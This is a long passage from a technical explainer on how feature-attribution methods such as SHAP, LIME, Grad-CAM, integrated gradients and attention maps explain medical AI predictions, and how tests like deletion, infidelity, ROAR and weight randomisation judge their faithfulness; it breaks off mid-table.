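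The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical models. They prove that, for a family of one-variable curves too simple for the theorem to cover, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for more than a quarter of randomly drawn curves. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image collections, explained 20 cases from each, and moved individual features by up to 10% of their range to see how the networks' outputs actually changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. None of the tables was clinical, so the error rate on patient records is still unknown.

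The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a user can convert their attributions into sensitivities. It also does not rule out the gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes. LIME is not covered either, because it lacks completeness, but this does not guarantee that LIME works.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many times their remedy must run the model on altered inputs. Their example is a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs can detect whether a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity. For a single feature, their formula gives 92% sensitivity after five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works best when somebody already suspects a small part of the input.

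### How defenders of SHAP can reply

A defender of SHAP can accept the theorem and argue that the fault lies in how people interpret SHAP values, not in the method. SHAP correctly compares a patient with others, and a doctor may well want to know why patient C's score differs from other patients' scores. If she wants to know what the score would be without the marker, she should cover the marker and run the model again.

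A defender of SHAP can also argue that removing features one at a time may miss features that matter. In the earlier example, the model responds to either a shadow or fluid. If a patient's scan shows both, removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so single removals would suggest that neither mattered, whereas SHAP credits both. Removing them together would reveal the dependence, but the number of combinations to try soon becomes unmanageable, and Shapley values are a principled way to summarise their effects.

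Some critics of SHAP also don't blame Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that SHAP's failings come from the usual choice of the function *v*, and that a different choice could fix them. This still concedes a serious problem, since the SHAP values in common use would then be calculated from the wrong function. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that attributions depend heavily on the choice of *v*.

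The reply about the comparison question seems mathematically right, but it is less reassuring in a clinic because the display rarely states the baseline, and researchers have read attributions as predictions of what a change would do, even in published papers.

### Correlated features and patients who could not exist

Both methods need the model's scores for hypothetical patients. LIME for tabular data creates them by adding noise to each value separately. The usual form of SHAP replaces the features it leaves out with values from other people, ignoring how features are related. *Which Explanation Makes Sense?* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation methods on cervical cancer records that include a woman's age and her age at first intercourse. Varying these separately can produce a 20-year-old whose first intercourse was at 26. The model was trained on no such patient,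 so its score for her is more or less arbitrary, but that score still affects the explanation of a real patient's risk.

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP avoids this by varying the missing features as they vary among patients who share the values already revealed. But to make the calculation practical, they then assume that features are independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the version that keeps the correlations between features observational and the version that assumes independence interventional.

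Observational SHAP can credit features the model never uses. Suppose the toy patients' records also state who is bed-bound, and that this coincides exactly with the marker because only bed-bound patients have portable films. The classifier does not use this entry, but observational SHAP still gives patient C 0.209 for being bed-bound, 0.209 for the marker and 0.114 for the opacity. This is because knowing that she is bed-bound raises the expected score as much as seeing the marker does, and the method counts that rise as a contribution. Interventional SHAP gives the unused entry zero. It is the better choice for finding out what the model's output depended on, but it relies on scores for impossible patients.

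Correlated features can also make explanations differ between models. When two features carry nearly the same information, training may produce a model that relies on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of a lending model retrained 20 times with different random seeds. SHAP may rank income first in about half the versions and the ratio of debt to income first in the others. The paper proves that with such features no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It does not fault SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. If a hospital updates its model and a patient's explanation changes while her score stays the same, both explanations may be faithful, each to a different model.

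### Do repeated runs agree?

LIME can give different reasons for the same score from the same model if it is run twice, because it draws its altered copies at random. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the reasons vary most for patients who resemble few others in the data, or whose scores lie close to the decision threshold. These are often the patients whose scores doctors most want explained.

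Kernel SHAP is exact only when it tries every subset of the features. Amparore and colleagues report that the standard software by default tries at most 2F + 2,048 subsets for F features. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets and twelve have 4,096, so with more than eleven features the software tries only a sample of the subsets, and SHAP's results become random as well.

To measure the effect, Amparore and colleagues built a test framework called LEAF and used it on four health-related datasets: drug consumption (10 features), heart risk (15), breast cancer (30) and arrhythmia (279). They trained six types of classifier on each dataset, then used LIME and SHAP to explain 100 cases 50 times each. They scored how much the lists of top features overlapped between runs. For example, two lists of four features that share three contain five distinct features, so their overlap is 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

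On the drug table, SHAP gave the same list every time, as it should with ten features. On the larger tables it did not, and Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. SHAP's lists overlapped slightly more between runs on average, but both methods sometimes gave very different lists for the same case. Small neural networks and support vector classifiers, which separate the classes with a curved boundary, were the hardest to explain. Some of the support vector classifiers were also poor models, and the one for arrhythmia was right only half the time. In a further test on 500 heart-risk cases, explanations were about as unstable when the network was right as when it was wrong, so an unstable explanation is a weak sign of a bad prediction.

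Explanations that add up to the model's score can still be unstable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that 3,240 Kernel SHAP explanations reproduced the model's score to within rounding error, but it points out that they do so by construction, which is no evidence of stability. The same paper trained a second random forest on data with the numbers grouped into bins. The AUC was almost the same (0.9126 against the original's 0.9138), but the typical attribution shifted, nearly three times as much for SHAP as for LIME.

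### When the methods disagree

In LEAF's worked example, a random forest gave a person a 0.72 probability of being a frequent caffeine user. When LIME and SHAP were each set to return four features, they returned different ones. Amparore and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the methods define importance differently. A feature that sharply separates this person from the average can be important under SHAP's definition but not under LIME's, if small changes to it would not affect the prediction.

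The other measurements in the example also favoured different methods. LIME's simple model agreed better with the forest in the surrounding neighbourhood, scoring 0.76 against SHAP's 0.38, but this comparison favours LIME because LIME optimises for that agreement. SHAP came closer to the person's own score, but its top four features gave 0.67 instead of 0.72, because its values add up to the score only when every feature is shown. SHAP's explanation was also the better guide to changing the forest's answer.

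Amparore and colleagues tested that last use separately by changing features until the explanation predicted that the classification would switch. In an example they chose because the explanation worked, a fictional 49-year-old woman who smoked had a heart-risk score of 0.81. Changing three features as SHAP suggested, including lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, brought the score to about 0.49. Across the drug table, such advice was dependable for linear and logistic models but poor for neural networks, nearest-neighbour and support vector classifiers, whichever method produced it.

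Ayad and colleagues compared seven methods of explaining a random forest's predictions on the cervical cancer records, which cover 858 women and 35 features. For a patient whom the records list as having cancer, all the methods ranked a history of human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of the disease, as the most important factor. The three versions of SHAP also agreed on her ten most important features, whereas another method gave more weight to smoking and age. Ayad and colleagues suggest that agreement between methods should raise a user's confidence. But it should do so only to the extent that the methods are independent, and the three versions of SHAP share most of their assumptions because they all estimate Shapley values.

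No method did best on every measure, and some of the study's conclusions need correcting. Ayad and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the top 30% of features in each method's ranking and retraining the model. Accuracy fell to 53% with Tree SHAP's ranking but dropped by only 15% with LIME's, and they concluded that LIME was the most faithful. But a small drop is usually taken as a sign that the ranking missed important features. The rankings were also averaged over many women, so the test could not determine whether any one woman's explanation was right.

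Ayad and colleagues' stability results are also hard to use, because the text describes LIME as the most stable method in one place and among the least stable in another. In the results table, Kernel SHAP gave similar patients much less similar explanations than Tree SHAP did (1.44 versus 0.36, where lower is better), although both methods estimate Shapley values. Nearly half of the 1,677 patients in the final dataset were artificial, and Ayad and colleagues created them before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the test set could contain records closely resembling those used in training. They propose that clinicians choose a method by weighting the measures according to their needs, such as a short list for an older patient at high risk. A doctor's preference for a short list is a good reason to present the explanation that way, but it doesn't affect whether the list is true.

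User satisfaction is no better a guide. *ProfileXAI* (2025) compared SHAP, LIME and a rule-based method called Anchor. SHAP received the highest satisfaction ratings on both datasets, about 0.2 points above LIME, but it was also less robust to changes in the input.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark that compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets from many fields. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in score. The faithfulness measure runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the features with large attributions are the ones that change the score. For cases that all the models got right, the paper reports averages between −0.08 and 0.28 for LIME, depending on how accurate the models were, and between 0.28 and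 0.57 for Kernel SHAP. LIME was more robust, as its explanations changed far less than Kernel SHAP's when the input changed slightly.

The settings probably explain part of this. Pereira and colleagues used a very narrow neighbourhood for LIME and only 200 altered copies per explanation, for tables that averaged more than 90 features. A LIME explanation that barely responds to the model would look both steady and unfaithful. More accurate models did not have more trustworthy explanations, and Pereira and colleagues think the complexity of the data matters more.

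Feature ablation scored higher than both LIME and SHAP on faithfulness, with averages above 0.80 and many individual results close to 1. Pereira and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this result. The test replaces features and measures how the model's output changes, and ablation produces its explanations the same way, so it was bound to do well.

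## How can an explanation be tested against the model?

There is no list of the true reasons for a neural network's output, so testers check explanations indirectly. They derive a prediction from the explanation, such as "the score will fall if we cover this region", then change the input or the model to see whether it comes true. Every such test depends on what they choose to change. Some tests can be used to rate the explanation of one patient's score, while others can only show whether an explanation method works in general.

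### Deleting and restoring what the explanation ranks highest

The commonest tests remove the features with the highest attributions and run the model again. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two versions for images. In the deletion test, the tester masks pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the score as the masked share grows. If the heatmap picked out the right pixels, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. In the insertion test, the tester starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. With *t* as the fraction of pixels masked or restored,

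deletion area = ∫₀¹ f(x without its top fraction t) dt

insertion area = ∫₀¹ f(x with only its top fraction t) dt

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human opinion. They give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognised the car from the road, a heatmap covering the road is correct, but it would score badly against a hand-drawn box around the car.

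For patient C, whose film shows both an opacity and a marker, deleting the marker lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70, and deleting the opacity as well lowers it to 0.10. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.60. Deleting the opacity first gives a larger area, 0.70, so the test correctly favours explanations that rank the marker first. But the test uses only the order of the features, so an explanation that gives the opacity a third of the credit gets the same area as one that gives it none, provided both rank the marker first.

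The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They used blur for insertion, because pasting a region onto a plain background creates sharp edges, which might make an oval region look like a balloon.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours the deletion test because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. It also found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. A method can therefore score well on one of the tests partly because of how sharp or spread out its maps are.

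*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, and calculates it with two kinds of mask because the choice of mask affects the result. The paper also proposes attributions that directly optimise these areas. They should score well for the same reason that feature ablation did well in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, so a high score is weak evidence that they are faithful.

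The paper uses an alternative measure, the minimal deletion set, which is the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. For patient C, the set depends on the hospital's threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, erasing the marker is enough, but at 0.50 the tester has to erase the opacity too.

### Is the named evidence necessary, and is it enough?

An explanation of a text model often consists of a set of words or sentences, called a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for a rationale *R*:

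comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Here *f* is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. High comprehensiveness means deleting the rationale lowers that probability. Sufficiency near zero means the rationale alone supports the prediction, so lower is better, despite the name. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as rationales and average the results.

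In one of ERASER's seven datasets, the task is to decide whether the report of a clinical trial shows that a treatment had an effect, and doctors marked the passages that support the answer. A model's agreement with those passages measures plausibility, which ERASER reports separately from faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues say it is an open question how best to measure faithfulness.

The two measures give these results for patient C:

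| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 0.20 | 0 |
| Marker | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0 | 0.80 |

The marker alone is enough for a score of 0.90, but a rationale that names only the marker has low comprehensiveness because the opacity keeps the score at 0.70 when the marker is removed. A rationale that names both features does best on both measures. Longer rationales tend to do better in general, since one that includes the whole input always has perfect sufficiency and usually has high comprehensiveness. The measures are therefore useful only for comparing rationales of similar length.

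*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a related problem with comparing attribution methods that spread their weight differently over the words. When testers remove words in proportion to their attributions, some methods remove more information than others, which makes the comparison unfair. The paper corrects for the expected loss of information.

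### Do the numbers predict what happens?

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the size of the attributions as well as their order. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict and the change that actually occurs:

INFD(φ) = E [ ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

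In this formula, φ is the list of attributions, *I* is a change to the patient's data, and *E* is an average over the changes the tester chooses. Zero is a perfect result. For patient C, *Iᵢ* is 1 if the tester removes feature *i* and 0 otherwise, so the predicted fall in score is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

The table below compares two explanations of her score. X gives the SHAP values with the general population as baseline (opacity 0.171, marker 0.361). Y gives the fall in score from removing each feature alone (opacity 0, marker 0.20).

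| Removed from C's film | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted by X | Fall predicted by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 0 | 0.171 | 0 |
| Marker | 0.20 | 0.361 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.532 | 0.20 |
| **Mean squared error, single removals** | | **0.028** | **0** |
| **Mean squared error, all three** | | **0.042** | **0.120** |

When the test uses only single removals, Y necessarily has the lower error, because it consists of the results of those removals. When the joint removal is added at equal weight, X has the lower error, because Y predicts a fall of 0.20 and the score falls by 0.80. X is also close to the best possible result on that test. Even the best pair of numbers, 0.20 and 0.40, has an error of 0.040, since no sum of two separate effects can describe this model exactly. X has the lower error once the joint removal makes up more than about 9% of the trials.

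Yeh and colleagues prove that several popular methods are each optimal for a particular choice of changes to the input. Removing one feature at a time is the best method if the tester does the same. The gradient is best for very small changes to single features. Shapley values are best if the tester removes combinations of features, weighted as in Kernel SHAP. A report of low infidelity therefore means little unless it states which changes the tester made.

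Yeh and colleagues treat this flexibility as an advantage, because a tester can choose changes that suit the data. For images, they suggest removing square patches instead of scattered pixels, because a missing pixel's neighbours reveal most of what it showed.

A cruder check is completeness, which SHAP passes trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out.

Yeh and colleagues also define a measure of stability, called max-sensitivity. It is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance *r*:

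SENS(φ, x, r) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave every patient the same explanation would be perfectly stable. But Yeh and colleagues found that averaging explanations over nearby inputs, within limits, usually made them both more stable and more faithful by the infidelity measure.

### When tests disagree about the same explanation

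Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each choose a different winner. The model has four on-off features, and adding a feature never lowers the score. A case with all four features scores 1.00 after rescaling. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Three explanations rank different pairs of features highest:

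| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Features 3 and 4 look unimportant when the tester removes them one at a time, but removing both lowers the score by 0.95. Infidelity with single removals misses this, but comprehensiveness detects it.

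If two thermometers disagree about a patient's temperature, at least one of them is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness are different, because they measure different quantities. They write a test of an explanation *e* in a common form:

Faith(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

A tester has to choose all three parts of the test. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs *ω* to compare with the patient's own. The rule *ℓ* gives each comparison a mark that depends on the explanation's claims about the model. The operation *A* combines the marks, usually by averaging them. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published measures fit this form. Some check whether attributions predict changes in the model's score. Others check whether the score depends on the named features, or whether those features are enough to support it.

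The two infidelity results for patient C use the same marking rule and averaging, and differ only in the comparisons. If C's doctor takes Y's zero for the opacity to mean "erasing the opacity from this film would not change the score", single removals are the right comparisons and Y is correct. If the doctor takes it to mean "the model ignores opacities", the joint removal matters too, and Y is misleading. Neither claim applies to X, because X compares C with the population.

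Averaging is also a choice, and it lets good predictions offset a bad one. A hospital worried about rare but serious errors could instead judge an explanation by its worst prediction.

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to the letters in which American lenders must tell people the principal reasons they were refused credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But removing either of the first two factors would remove the whole 4. If the figure for credit use were a typing error, the applicant would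 have no reason to check it.

A doctor who relies on explanations to catch a mistyped laboratory value could miss it for the same reason. Changing one factor at a time fails as a test when either of two factors is enough for a refusal, so Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that this test should always decide whether an explanation is faithful.

Tests can also give conflicting results on real data. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, one faithfulness measure scored feature ablation far above LIME and Kernel SHAP, but on a version of the deletion test, all three methods averaged about 0.50 for models of moderate accuracy.

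Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared two models that classify brain tumours, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained one of them to produce heatmaps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. Its heatmaps peaked inside the tumour in 36% of cases, against 27% for the ordinary model. It scored better on the insertion test (0.78 against 0.73) but worse on the deletion test (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), and both models scored 0.57 on a test that removes whole regions.

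These differences are small compared with the variation between groups of patients. The comparison also involves two different models, whose scores may respond differently to masking even if their heatmaps are equally good. Still, a researcher who published only the insertion result could have reported an improvement in faithfulness that the other tests do not support.

### Masked images that the model has never seen

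Masking part of a scan can lower the model's score by removing information, or by making the scan look unlike anything in the training data. Masking tests assume the first cause. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified ordinary photographs with 76.68% accuracy, which fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. But a new network trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

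*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found a similar problem with breast MRI. The dataset had 1,022 samples, each showing one breast and labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers used 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The model was a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and uses a calculation called attention to combine information between them.

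Poolpol and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, which builds a map from the activity of one internal layer. They ran the deletion test with four kinds of mask, and also deleted patches in random order as a control. Black masks used a value darker than anything in the test scans. Attention masking leaves the image alone and excludes the chosen patches from the network's calculation. These are the deletion areas for three of the methods, where lower is better:

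| Mask | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black masks, Grad-CAM was barely better than random and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed (0.347 and 0.336), so its larger lead over random came almost entirely from the change in the control's score. Black patches reduced the model's confidence almost as quickly in random places as in the places Grad-CAM chose. A tester who used only black masks might have concluded that none of the methods worked.

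The choice of mask also affected which method scored highest, although Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the leading methods throughout. These two had similar scores but produced noticeably different maps for a scan without a lesion. In a malignant case, most methods highlighted the lesion, but their scores varied widely.

Methods score differently partly because some produce maps specific to one diagnosis and others don't. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three diagnoses and ignored the direction of each effect, its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475. A map that is the same for every diagnosis is therefore at a disadvantage when compared with a map for "malignant".

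The model was right only 57% of the time and found only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues correctly argue that an explanation should be faithful to a poor model as well as a good one, but they accept that stronger models might produce a different ranking. The results are also averages over the test set.

Attention masking works only for transformers, and even there it may not fully solve the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must be able to handle the changed inputs properly. For masking, the second condition means that the model must have been trained on masked inputs. A network trained only with every patch present might still behave oddly when some are missing.

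### Removing features and retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' solution is to retrain the model on the altered images, a test they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
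4. Measure how far their accuracy falls, and compare the fall with that from removing pixels at random.

If a method is good, removing the pixels it ranks as most important and retraining the network should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random. On three large collections of photographs, the basic methods, including gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than random removal. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did much better. The test takes a lot of computation, because Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method at each level of removal.

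ROAR produces one result for a method and a dataset, so it cannot test the explanation of an individual patient's prediction. It also no longer tests the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) says that ROAR measures how well a method finds the important features of a dataset more than how it explains a particular model.

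Retraining can hide the original model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a developer erases all the markers and retrains the toy classifier at the hospital where everyone with an opacity has pneumonia and nobody else does. The new model can diagnose everyone from the opacities, so accuracy does not fall. This suggests that the marker was unimportant, even though it determined the original model's score for patient B. Redundant features cause a similar problem, because accuracy may not fall until the tester has removed all of them. Hooker and colleagues therefore repeat the test at several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop.

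Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a method always removes the outline of a tumour, the gap still shows the tumour's shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR persistently favours blurry attributions, as does ROAD, a later test designed to keep altered images closer to natural ones.

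### Randomising the model's weights

A heatmap can look convincing because it traces the edges of the organs in a scan, which requires no knowledge of the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the heatmap again. If the new map looks like the old one, the method was not describing the trained model. They randomise all the weights at once, then layer by layer cumulatively, and then each layer on its own.

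The logic is easiest to follow in a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation. In a companion test, the network is trained on images with shuffled labels, and its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by the rank order of their pixels, their visual structure and the pattern of their edges. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were two of the methods that failed.

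Failing this test is a serious problem for a method, but passing it shows only that the method responds to the model. A map can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong about the trained model. SHAP and single removals both depend on the model's scores, so both would normally pass, and the test cannot be used to choose between X and Y for patient C. The same limit applies when the test is run on a single patient's film.

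Later studies also question how strongly a failed test counts against a method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results depend on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that they also depend on the images and the task. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and one with random weights may both produce maps of that object, so the similarity doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images designed to avoid this problem.

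### Planting a feature whose influence is known

Those pictures contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the tester knew which object each network needed. The maps highlighted the right object for each network and looked different from those for a random network. In medical imaging, a tester could add a printed marker to every training film that shows pneumonia, train a model on them, and check whether the heatmaps fall on the marker.

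Planted features can also show whether a test works. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the top-ranked features without retraining the model, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12 useless features, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

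Planting a feature does not guarantee that the model uses it. A network might learn to recognise pneumonia from the lungs and ignore the planted marker, and a heatmap highlighting the lungs would then be correct. The tester must confirm the marker's influence separately by adding and removing it and recording the model's score, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 films. The tester can then judge the explanation of a single film.

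The result applies to a model that the tester built, which may behave differently from the one used in the clinic. A planted marker is also small and sharply defined, so a method that finds it every time could still miss a diffuse shortcut, like the signal that identified the hospital in the study by Zech and colleagues.

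## Do heatmaps on medical scans show what the model used?

A heatmap can highlight the disease on a scan and still be wrong about what the model used. Radiologists usually check whether the colour lies on the disease, so they can miss this error. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion and attention maps are four common kinds of heatmap. They compute different quantities, and each can highlight areas that the model's score did not depend on.

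### Grad-CAM

The later layers of an image network hold a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM combines the grids into a heatmap in three steps, which Akter and colleagues write out for their brain tumour classifier:

1. For each grid, find how much the score would rise if the value in each cell rose slightly, and average this slope over all the cells. The average is the grid's weight.
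2. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
3. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the result over the scan.

αₖ = (1/n) Σₚ ∂y/∂Fₖ(p)  map(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖFₖ(p))

Here *y* is the score before the network converts it to a probability, *Fₖ(p)* is the value of grid *k* in cell *p*, and *n* is the number of cells.

The averaging in the first step can put the colour in the wrong place. Suppose a grid has two cells, one over the lung with the value 4 and one over a printed marker with the value 1, and the score is twice the marker's value. The slopes are 0 for the lung and 2 for the marker, so the weight is their average, 1. The heatmap then shows 4 over the lung and 1 over the marker, even though the lung cell has no effect on the score.

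Akter and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which avoids this error at its last layer because it averages each grid before calculating the score, so the slope is the same in every cell. But it has another problem. For scans of 384 × 384 pixels, the last grids have only 12 × 12 cells. Each cell sits over a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but earlier layers have already mixed in information from a much wider area. A bright cell over the lung may owe its value to something outside the lung. (MedicalPatchNet, a network that scores each patch of a film separately, avoids this by design.)

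### Integrated gradients

This method starts from a baseline image and gradually fades in the patient's scan. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, chose between a black baseline and one of average brightness, and used 36 steps. At each step the method measures the slope of the score for every pixel. A pixel's attribution is its average slope multiplied by its total change in brightness:

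IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

where *x* is the scan and *x′* is the baseline.

Patient C, whose film shows both an opacity and a marker, illustrates the problem with the fading. Let *o* and *m* be the visibility of the opacity and the marker, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose the toy classifier's score is 0.10 + 0.60*o* + 0.80*m* − 0.60*om*, which matches its four known scores. The slope for the opacity is 0.60 at the start of the fade and falls to zero by the end, when the marker is fully visible. The average slope is 0.30, so the opacity gets 0.30, and the marker gets 0.50 by the same method. These add up to the difference in score between her film and a blank one. But the opacity's 0.30 comes entirely from partly faded images, and erasing the opacity from her actual film would not change the score.

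Multiplying by brightness can also mislead. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the model responds to it. A collapsed lung leaves a dark, air-filled space, so the heatmap may be nearly blank where the evidence is. White bone gets a larger attribution than grey tissue for the same slope.

### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one patch of the scan at a time and records how far the model's score falls. For their audit *Attention Without Grounding* (July 2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each chest X-ray into a grid of 16 × 16 patches, replaced one patch at a time with mid-grey and ran the model 256 times per X-ray.

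Of the four methods, this one comes closest to testing what the score depends on. But a bright patch shows only that putting grey there changed the score. The grey square itself may have caused the change, since it could resemble an opacity. Black masks had a similar effect on the breast MRI model that Poolpol and colleagues tested.

Occlusion can also fail to highlight areas that mattered. Like other methods that remove one part of the image at a time, it misses two shadows that are each enough for a high score, because the score stays high when only one is covered. It can also miss a faint sign spread across the whole lung, since covering any one patch leaves most of the sign visible.

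### Attention maps

Transformers represent each patch of a scan as a list of numbers, or vector. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes an answer, represents the words in the same way. In each attention step, the model updates a word or patch by taking a weighted average of the other vectors:

new vector = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where the weights aⱼ add up to 1

An attention map shows the model's attention weights, such as those from the last word of the question to each image patch. The model computes these weights anyway, so making the map takes little extra time. Xiong and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds for one, compared with 2.6 seconds for occlusion and 7.6 seconds for integrated gradients.

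Attention weights don't measure what the patches' vectors contain. Suppose a lung patch gets a weight of 0.9 and a marker patch gets 0.1. If the lung's vector has no effect on the log-odds and the marker's would add 20 at full weight, the weighted contributions are 0 and 2. The map makes the lung look nine times as important, though the whole effect comes from the marker. In later layers the vectors have also exchanged information, so the lung's vector may contain information about the marker. Researchers also have to choose which layers to use, and Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged layers 10 to 20. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through successive layers, while gradient-weighted attention adjusts them by the slope of the output, so the two methods can give different maps for the same answer.

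Commercial developers use these methods. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Grad-CAM variant, attention rollout and attention maps for a model that drafts radiology reports. On the same X-ray, a question about a collapsed lung and a question about rib fractures produce different maps, each highlighting the relevant anatomy. The maps therefore change with the question, but they would do so even if the model found the right anatomy and then based its answer on something else.

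### Overlap with the lesion is not faithfulness

Researchers usually grade a heatmap against a region that a radiologist has marked. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest point lies inside the region. Other measures calculate the share of the map's total brightness inside it, or the area common to both divided by the area they cover together (intersection over union, or IoU). All of them measure overlap, which depends on the model as well as on the map:

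| What the model used | Map covers the lesion | Map misses the lesion |
|---|---|---|
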